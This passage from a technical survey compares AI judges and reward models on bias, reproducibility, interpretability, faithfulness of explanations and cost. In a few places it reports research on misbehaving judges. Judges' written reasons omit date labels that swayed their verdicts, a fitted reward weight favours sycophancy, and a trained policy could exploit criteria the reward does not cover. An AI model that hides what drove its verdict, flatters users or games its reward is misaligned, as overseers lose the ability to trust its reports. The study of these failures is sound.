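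ArmoRM may favor both Llama's style, because its backbone is a Llama model, and GPT-4's, because GPT-4 supplied most of its ratings. Using it to compare a Llama model with an unrelated one is therefore risky, as is using GPT-4o to compare itself with other models. When ranking finished models, developers can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from an unrelated family or by averaging several judges. But in reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best when it shares its origin with the policy, so a developer may need one judge for training and an unrelated one for checking the result.

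## Can anyone see why the judge chose as it did?

The reasons for a judge's choice are only partly visible. ArmoRM shows exactly how its 19 ratings add up to a score, but not how it arrived at each rating. A prompted judge can explain its choice in words, but the explanation may leave out what influenced the choice. Some newer designs combine the two approaches by having a language model grade each answer against written criteria, then turning the grades into a score with a weighted sum that developers can read and change.

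"Transparent" can mean three different things. If a judge's weights are public, anyone can download it, rerun it and study its internal workings. If its score comes with a breakdown, a developer can see how much each quality contributed. If it writes an explanation, a reader gets reasons in ordinary language. Many judges offer only some of these:

| Judge | Public weights | Score breakdown | Written explanation |
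|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | yes | yes, by objective | no |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | no | if the prompt asks for separate ratings | if the prompt asks for one |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | yes | if the prompt asks for separate ratings | if the prompt asks for one |

### Running the same judge again

Anyone who keeps a copy of ArmoRM's public weights can reproduce a published score years later, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If a company updates or retires a commercial model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Researchers may not know which version they used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve judges on Amazon's Bedrock service, where several model names were not tied to a fixed version. To check for changes, the researchers had every judge score the same 12 essays three times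 during the study.

A new version of a model can judge very differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Picking 30% at random would have changed 70% of the selection on average. Much of the change probably happened because the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score, which left their order almost to chance. Both versions have public weights, so a user could go back to the old one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also warn that a score can change when only the judge has changed.

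A prompted judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even when its weights are public, because it often picks its words partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed between runs at temperature 1. ArmoRM has no such randomness, but its published benchmark scores still vary. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 72.5 on RMB, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 team reported 64.6. Since ArmoRM's weights are fixed, the difference probably comes from how each team ran or averaged the test.

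### What ArmoRM's breakdown shows

Wang and colleagues presented ArmoRM as interpretable, meaning that people can understand its scores, and steerable, meaning that people can adjust them. In their example, 40% of a score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who saw this split would notice the bias towards long answers and could then base the score on helpfulness alone.

ArmoRM does provide such a split. All answers to one prompt get the same weights, so

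B's lead over A = Σ weight_i × (B's adjusted rating_i − A's adjusted rating_i)

In the worked example from the section on ArmoRM's scoring, B beat A by 0.607 to 0.497. There are two ways to break down this lead of 0.110:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity penalty included in each rating | +0.035 | +0.075 | 0 | 0.110 |
| Verbosity penalty shown separately | −0.070 | +0.045 | +0.135 | 0.110 |

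Both rows are exact, but they suggest different reasons for the result. In the first, B wins mainly because it is more correct. The second shows that A would have won without the penalty, so B won because it was shorter. The second breakdown is more useful to a developer who wants to know what would change the winner.

Neither breakdown explains the ratings themselves. ArmoRM gives no written reasons, so a correctness rating of 0.60 doesn't identify a mistake in the answer. That rating is the output of a network with 8 billion parameters, and most of the other ratings predict the grades GPT-4 would have given.

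The objectives also overlap, which makes the weights hard to interpret. If two objectives always had identical ratings, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same score as weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so training would not favor either pair. ArmoRM's objectives are not identical, but two are called helpfulness and several others measure general quality, so a small weight on one helpfulness rating doesn't mean that helpfulness counted for little. Overlap may also help explain why code complexity had the largest weight when the prompt asked for synonyms of "beautiful".

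The gate learned its weights from preference pairs, so no person chose them. A developer can read and replace the weights, but replacing them may not work as simply as in Wang and colleagues' example. Even a score based only on helpfulness could favour wordy answers, because most of the original ratings tend to rise with verbosity.

### Looking inside the network

Public weights let researchers examine a reward model's internal workings as well as its ratings. In April 2026, *reward-lens* compared the internal workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs a single score. The comparison used about 695 RewardBench pairs per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

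Both networks have 32 layers, each with two components. An attention component brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward component processes the result. All 64 components add their outputs to a running representation of the text. Because the last step from representation to score is linear, it is possible to calculate how much each component added:

score = contribution of the input + sum of the 64 components' contributions + a constant

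In Skywork, any two qualities shared at least nine of the ten components that contributed most. In ArmoRM, they shared only six to eight. The gap between the two answers' scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers, whatever the quality. In ArmoRM, this happened on average between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the quality, and the point varied much more between pairs of answers. One might expect these differences from a model trained on separate objectives, but they don't show that ArmoRM has a distinct part for safety or honesty.

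A component may add a lot to the score even though the score would hardly change without it. To test this, the experiment took one component's output for the worse answer, inserted it while the model was processing the better answer, and measured how much the score changed. Researchers call this activation patching. If contributions were a good guide, the components that added most would also cause the largest changes. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two measures:

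| Quality | ArmoRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Correctness | +0.13 | −0.26 |
| Safety | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Mean | −0.03 | −0.26 |

For ArmoRM, there was almost no relation on average between how much a component contributed to the score and how much replacing its output changed the score. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward component contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward component changed the score by 30 points. *reward-lens* explains that other parts of the network can make up for a late component, whereas everything later depends on the early ones. Because a change in the first layer disturbs all later processing, a large effect there doesn't mean that the model assesses helpfulness in that layer.

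The patching results come from very little data. Testing every component took about half an hour per pair, and the experiment used only one pair for each quality. For ArmoRM, the experiment also measured the score along the average of the 19 objective directions, without the gate's weights or the verbosity penalty, so the mean of −0.03 describes a simplified version of ArmoRM. A better test would use many more pairs and combine the 19 directions with the gate's weights for each prompt. Outsiders can't run any version of this test on GPT-4o or Claude, because they don't have the models' weights.

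### Do a prompted judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A judge's written explanation helps show why it chose an answer only if it mentions what influenced the choice. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* by falsely labelling one answer in each pair as from 2025 and the other as from 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge picked an answer when it had the newer date. They also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date.

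They used 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of creative texts:

| Judge | Explanatory answers: shift towards newer label | Explanations that mention the date | Creative texts: shift towards newer label | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
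| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on creative texts, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them when judging explanatory answers, but the dates still affected both models' choices. With only 100 pairs per test, chance could explain the smallest shifts but is very unlikely to explain one of 30 points or more.

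The judges in this experiment had to give their choice and a short reason in a fixed format. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), prints a prompt with this format, in which the choice comes first, so the reason can't have influenced it. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on explanations written after the choice, but weaker evidence about judges that reason before they choose, as with the Arena-Hard prompt.

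Having a judge reason before it chooses doesn't guarantee an accurate account of why it chose as it did either. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which examines this problem in judges of summaries, cites earlier work in which hints clearly influenced reasoning models' answers, but the models seldom mentioned the hints in their reasoning.

Another way to check a judge is to compare its overall verdict with its own ratings for separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the match between them "schematic adherence". *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calculates it by fitting a regression:

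overall verdict = constant + Σ b_i × rating_i + error

A second version adds squares and products of the ratings, and the reported score comes from whichever version fits better. The score is the share of variation in the verdicts that the ratings explain. It ranged from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini, so about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained even in the best case.

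A judge can use its criteria and still get a low figure, because the regression uses the same weights for every prompt. A judge that sensibly gave safety more weight for dangerous requests would score below 1, and so would ArmoRM, even though its score is an exact sum. Developers can avoid the problem by having a program calculate the verdict from the ratings, as Microsoft did for Phi-4. The breakdown is then exact, but the ratings are still as hard to explain as ArmoRM's.

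### Right verdicts for poor reasons

An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. (This is a different team from ArmoRM's.) They used GPT-5 to split the experts' explanations into separate points, asked each judge for its five main reasons, and had another language model match the two lists one to one. For each pair of answers,

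rationale consistency = matched human reasons / all human reasons

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. The experts had noted that the other answer left out the product's name and broke the length limit. o3 found both faults and matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none of the four, and praised the winning answer's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

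Across the benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The test is somewhat strict, because valid reasons the experts didn't mention get no credit, and a model that gives five reasons can't match all of a list of seven. It also measures whether the stated reasons agree with people's, not whether they produced the verdict.

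Generative reward models such as RM-R1 are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered rationale consistency. They multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. This raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, and accuracy was 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench than with training on verdicts alone. *Judging the Justification* (2026) also trains judges to prefer sound reasons. In one of its examples, two assessments correctly choose the same answer, but one accepts the rejected answer's false conversion to "about 5 minutes".

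### Rewards built from written criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from criteria that people can read. They started with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a long description of how Claude should behave, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria. Each has a definition and a scoring scale. For their experiments, they used 89 criteria, mostly ones on which the candidate answers differed enough to be informative. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and

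reward = Σ weight_j × score_j

The weights are the same for every prompt. Gaebler and colleagues estimated the initial weights from rankings of answers that a language model made using the constitution as a guide. They did this separately for each of the three models they planned to train.

For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. An ordinary reward model might learn the same preference without anyone noticing, but here it was visible as a labelled weight. Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight to a penalty, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt, and trained the model on those answers. They then asked it to rate the same text after a user had said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, both for all three models and for a kind of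 text that was not in the training data.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried constraining the signs of the weights. Desirable behaviours could have only positive or zero weights, and undesirable ones only negative or zero weights. Two criteria about political arguments were unconstrained. For the other criteria, the preference data determined how much a behaviour counted, but not whether it was good or bad. ArmoRM's gate also has a sign constraint, but it rules out negative weights for all objectives, even verbosity. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results with and without their constraints, so the constraints are better seen as a safeguard than as a proven improvement.

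Limiting what a reward model can measure may also keep out some biases. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to increasingly favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the written criteria changed little, even without sign constraints. One criterion measured whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

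The criteria make the reward easier to read and change, but a language model still supplies every score and can be wrong. Gaebler and colleagues tested only a few of the possible weight changes and chose answers from fixed sets. Reinforcement learning would optimise the reward more strongly, and the model being trained might then exploit behaviours that the criteria don't cover.

A long list of criteria can also make a judgment look more careful than it was. Liu, Yan and colleagues examined an existing set of model-written rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. When they removed a few criteria at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. Either many criteria repeated one another or the judge didn't rely on them much.

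CDRRM first compares the two answers and ties each observation to specific passages in the prompt and answer. It then writes a short rubric, which a judge uses to choose a winner and justify the choice. This makes the reasons easier to check. The 8-billion-parameter version also scored 85.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.7 for ArmoRM. But the training rubrics came from a model that was shown which answer people had preferred and had to explain why. The rubric generator may therefore have learned to justify a choice as well as to set fair standards for making one.

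### Using ArmoRM's ratings separately

Researchers can also choose among ArmoRM's separate ratings as targets for other experiments. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used its HelpSteer helpfulness rating and its UltraFeedback honesty rating to rank thousands of language models by their answers to IFEval prompts. They then reweighted questions from five other benchmarks so that the scores would reproduce each ranking.

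The researchers tested the reweighted benchmarks on models with at least 70 billion parameters, none of which they had used to set the weights. The original benchmarks put 54.2% of pairs of these models in the same order as ArmoRM's helpfulness rating, while the reweighted benchmarks did so for 77.8%. For honesty, agreement rose from 55.9% to 77.4%. When the researchers used helpfulness ratings from a GPT-2-based reward model as the target, the reweighted benchmarks agreed on only 62.0% of pairs. The result therefore depends on which reward model defines "helpfulness", and neither reward model's ranking came directly from people.

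Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, used pairs of ArmoRM objectives to study what happens when users' preferences differ from those in training. They mixed two ratings with an adjustable weight α:

target = α × first rating + (1 − α) × second rating

Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with α = 0.1 and tested it on five individual objectives, three of which were not used in training. Separate ratings for each objective make such an experiment easy to set up, because changing the target requires changing only one number rather than collecting a new set of human labels.

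ArmoRM supplied both the training target and the test scores, so any error in its ratings could affect both. Its objectives overlap, so a higher score on an "unseen" objective may partly reflect what the model learned from the other two. Sahu and Wells took the ratings from ArmoRM's first stage, before the verbosity penalty is applied, so a model trained on them may learn to write wordier answers.

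## What does each judge cost to run?

A reward model is far cheaper to run than a prompted frontier model, but the smallest commercial models are now also affordable for most jobs. On the assumptions below, scoring 128,000 answers costs about $2 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, $22 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1,740 with Claude Fable 5.2. These figures exclude the cost of building the judge, which can be much larger for a new reward model.

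### Where the cost comes from

A reward model only reads text, while a prompted judge reads longer input and usually also writes an explanation. Writing costs more than reading because a language model can process a whole input at once but must generate output one token at a time. For the current models in this section, Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input.

Comparing answers in pairs can also add calls. With 16 answers, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 120. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. A knockout finds only the best answer, but DPO also needs a rejected one. If the judge's preferences are consistent, the worst answer is among the eight first-round losers, and finding it takes seven more comparisons.

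### Judging 128,000 answers

Suppose a developer has 8,000 prompts with 16 answers each, as in Frick and colleagues' training experiment. Assume that a prompt has 100 tokens, an answer 400 and the judge's instructions 200, and that a prompted judge writes 200 tokens per call. These lengths are realistic for short chats, since Lail and Markham put the average RewardBench 2 example at about 576 tokens.

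With Haiku 5.5, a million tokens cost $0.10 as input and $0.50 as output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Method | Calls | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each answer | 128,000 | $22 | $1,741 |
| Knockout | 120,000 | $25 | $2,016 |
| Knockout, both orders | 240,000 | $50 | $4,032 |
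| All pairs | 960,000 | $202 | $16,128 |
| All pairs, both orders | 1,920,000 | $403 | $32,256 |

The reward model processes 500 tokens per answer, or 64 million in total. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the whole job takes about 10¹⁸ operations. A data-centre GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 43 minutes. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs about $2, and the scores rank all 16 answers to each prompt. If the software used the GPU only a tenth as efficiently, the reward model would cost as much as Haiku.

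The GPU also costs money when it is idle. Renting one for a full day would cost $72, enough to buy about 420,000 ratings from Haiku. A developer who occasionally needs a few thousand judgements will probably spend less on a prompted judge, even before counting the work of setting up a server.

The cost of a prompted judge depends heavily on how much it writes. If Fable reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each rating, the cost in the first row of the table would rise from $1,741 to about $12,000. Asking Haiku for only a score would cut its cost from $22 to about $9, but judges that gave no reasons were often less accurate in the experiments described earlier.

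If the provider charges for the input only once, the cost of repeated ratings rises more slowly than their number. In Lail and Markham's experiment, eight ratings from GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one. Eight ratings from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with added criteria, cost 1.3 times as much as a single GPT-5.4 rating. The same method with GPT-5.4 cost 5.3 times as much and was slightly less accurate.

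### Long answers and waiting time

Longer answers raise every figure in the table. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of AI-built websites, which could read the code and a recording of a person or program using the site. With the full code and the most thorough recordings, about 60% of the inputs to the paper's reward model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. At Fable's price, just reading two inputs of that length would cost $0.52, or $1.05 to read the pair in both orders.

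Making the recordings was expensive too, because an AI agent needed up to 30 model calls, one for each action. When Chi and colleagues used a reward model for reinforcement learning, they replaced the agent with a program that clicked and typed at random. The training run had 35 updates with 3,072 attempts each, so the judge had to assess more than 107,000 attempts at a website.

Speed also matters in reinforcement learning, because the policy can't learn from its answers until the scores arrive. Anthropic offers a 50% discount for batch processing, and OpenAI offers 40% off several models if it has eight hours to respond. These discounts suit a developer who is labelling a fixed dataset for DPO, but a reinforcement learning run with 35 updates would spend almost 12 days waiting if each batch of scores took eight hours. Fable's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast but costs twice as much.

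### Building the judge

ArmoRM cost its developers very little to train. Wang and colleagues needed only a CPU and one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, to train the ratings layer and the gate. They first had to run roughly 2.6 million answers, from the rated answers and preference pairs, through the backbone. On the assumptions above, that would take about 14 hours and cost $43.

This low cost was possible because other people had already paid for the backbone and the ratings. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) cites a project that spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements. At that rate, ArmoRM's roughly 520,000 examples rated by language models would have cost about $21,000, though the true figure may be lower because one call can rate several answers. The 65,000 examples rated by people would have cost at least $65,000, at Lambert's estimate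 of a dollar or more per human label.

Skywork-Reward-V2 needed far more data. If the answers were as short as in the example above, one pass through its 26 million preference pairs would take about 870 GPU-hours and cost $2,600. Checking the labels was probably the larger expense. People and language models produced about a million labelled pairs over eight rounds before the automatic stage began. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to label pairs on a large scale with the latest reasoning models. At the prices above, comparing the answers in all 40 million pairs of their original collection, in both orders, would cost about $17,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $1.3 million with Fable 5.2.

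A good reward model may not need so much data. In an early version of the project, a model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Chi and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 human votes. It agreed with voters about 70% of the time, compared with 69% for the best prompted judge they tested. The votes came from visitors to a public website, but a developer buying that many labels at a dollar each would spend about $20,000. A developer who replaced Fable, at $1,741 per job, would recover this after 12 jobs like the one above. Recovering it by replacing Haiku would take about 1,000 jobs, so the developer would need a better reason than cost, such as higher accuracy.

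A prompted judge needs no training data, and a developer can give it a new criterion in minutes, but must then rerun it on all the old answers to make their scores comparable with the new ones. If a change involves only ArmoRM's 19 existing objectives, a developer who has saved the ratings for each answer can combine them with new weights without running the model again. Adding a new objective would require new rated examples.

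### Replacing the judge with programs

Huang and colleagues designed PAJAMA to avoid paying for each verdict. GPT-4o writes Python programs that run locally and score answers. Some programs look for headings or linking words such as "therefore", some measure readability or the overlap between question and answer, and some use small language models to check facts or detect harmful content.

Each program scores both answers, and the answer with the higher score gets its vote. A statistical method then weights each program's votes by its estimated reliability. It estimates reliability from how often the program agrees with the others, so it needs no correct labels. On one dataset, the combined verdicts were right about 59% of the time with three programs and 82% with 52. A simple majority vote of the same 52 programs was about 5 percentage points less accurate.

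All 52 programs cost $0.053 to generate. Huang and colleagues used their verdicts to label three datasets and trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each. They compared these with reward models trained on the datasets' original labels, which came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each cell, the first number is for the original labels and the second for the programs' labels:

| Dataset | Cost of labels | RewardBench Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
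|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | $184 / $0.05 | 91.9 / 75.0 | 38.4 / 40.6 | 82.3 / 59.5 |
| JudgeLM | $133 / $0.05 | 95.3 / 66.8 | 48.7 / 57.4 | 73.7 / 45.7 |
| PandaLM | $300 / $0.05 | 94.4 / 83.2 | 42.4 / 31.9 | 79.6 / 58.5 |

(The higher costs are estimates of what the labels would have cost with GPT-4o.)

Huang and colleagues emphasise that labels from programs cost thousands of times less and gave better results on Chat Hard for two of the datasets. But only one of the six Chat Hard scores is above 50, the score expected from guessing. On ordinary chat and reasoning, the programs' labels lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points, a large loss for a saving of at most $300. The saving would be smaller today, since Haiku 5.5 could compare the roughly 60,000 Prometheus pairs for about $13. Programs make more sense for requirements that code can check exactly, such as a word limit.

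### How long will the price gap matter?

The price of small models has fallen quickly. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of what its predecessor cost at launch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI's price list gives $0.10 for the successor, GPT-6 Luna, the same price as Haiku 5.5.

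In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of about 13 a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a factor of 5 to 10 a year in *The Price of Progress*, while an earlier Epoch AI analysis found factors from 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

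A fixed reward model such as ArmoRM gets cheaper mainly because hardware improves. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the price of a prompted judge of a given quality fell 13-fold each year, its price relative to ArmoRM's would fall almost ninefold a year. A judge as good as Haiku, which now costs ten times as much as ArmoRM, would then match ArmoRM's price in about a year, and one as good as Fable would match it in about three. If the price fell fivefold each year instead, it would take about two years for a judge as good as Haiku and five and a half for one as good as Fable.

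However, reward models also improve. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 0.6 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as ArmoRM, but it averaged 70.9 on Liu and colleagues' seven tests, compared with ArmoRM's 67.4. About a year after ArmoRM's release, developers could therefore get at least the same average accuracy from a much cheaper model.

Part of the cost gap would remain even if both judges used models of the same size. In the example above, the prompted judge reads 700 tokens and writes 200, which at current price ratios costs as much as reading 1,700. The reward model reads only 500, so the prompted judge would cost about 3.4 times as much, though the difference might be only a few dollars.

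Developers who always want the most capable judge benefit less from falling prices. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, four times the price Lail and Markham list for GPT-5.4.

### Using the expensive judge only where it is needed

A cheap judge can handle the easy cases and pass the close ones to an expensive judge. The cost is then

total = cheap judge's cost for all cases + share passed on × expensive judge's cost for all cases

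If a reward model scored every answer for $2 and passed 20% of the knockout comparisons to Fable in both orders, the total would be about $809 instead of $4,032. This scheme depends on the reward model being less confident in comparisons it is likely to get wrong. If it confidently gives a bad answer a high score, it won't pass that comparison to Fable.

Lail and Markham gained little by bringing in GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 mini's ratings varied. One version of this approach made more GPT-5.4 calls for answers with varying ratings. It reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating, while eight ratings from the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times. The 74.9% figure comes from only about 340 questions, so the exact difference is uncertain.

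Part of the problem was that replacing the ratings of only some of the four answers rarely changed which one won. Replacing all four ratings might work better, and so might using the gap between a reward model's scores to identify uncertain cases, but Lail and Markham tested neither.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to decide where to spend their labelling effort. They started with pairs that people had labelled and converted the reward model's scores into p, the probability it gave to the human choice. For each pair, they then looked for up to k similar unchecked pairs to send to language models for labelling:

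k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A pair the reward model got wrong led to up to eight new pairs, while one it got right with 90% confidence led to one. This concentrated the expensive labelling on the kinds of question the reward model did poorly on.

For the much larger automatic stage, Liu and colleagues kept a pair's existing label if it matched the reward model's judgment and asked language models only about the rest. About 5 million pairs passed a related check without any new labelling. In the early version of the project, reward models improved most during this stage, whereas adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting model. They didn't report how much money the method saved or compare it with having language models label every pair. The method also misses wrong labels that match the reward model's judgment.
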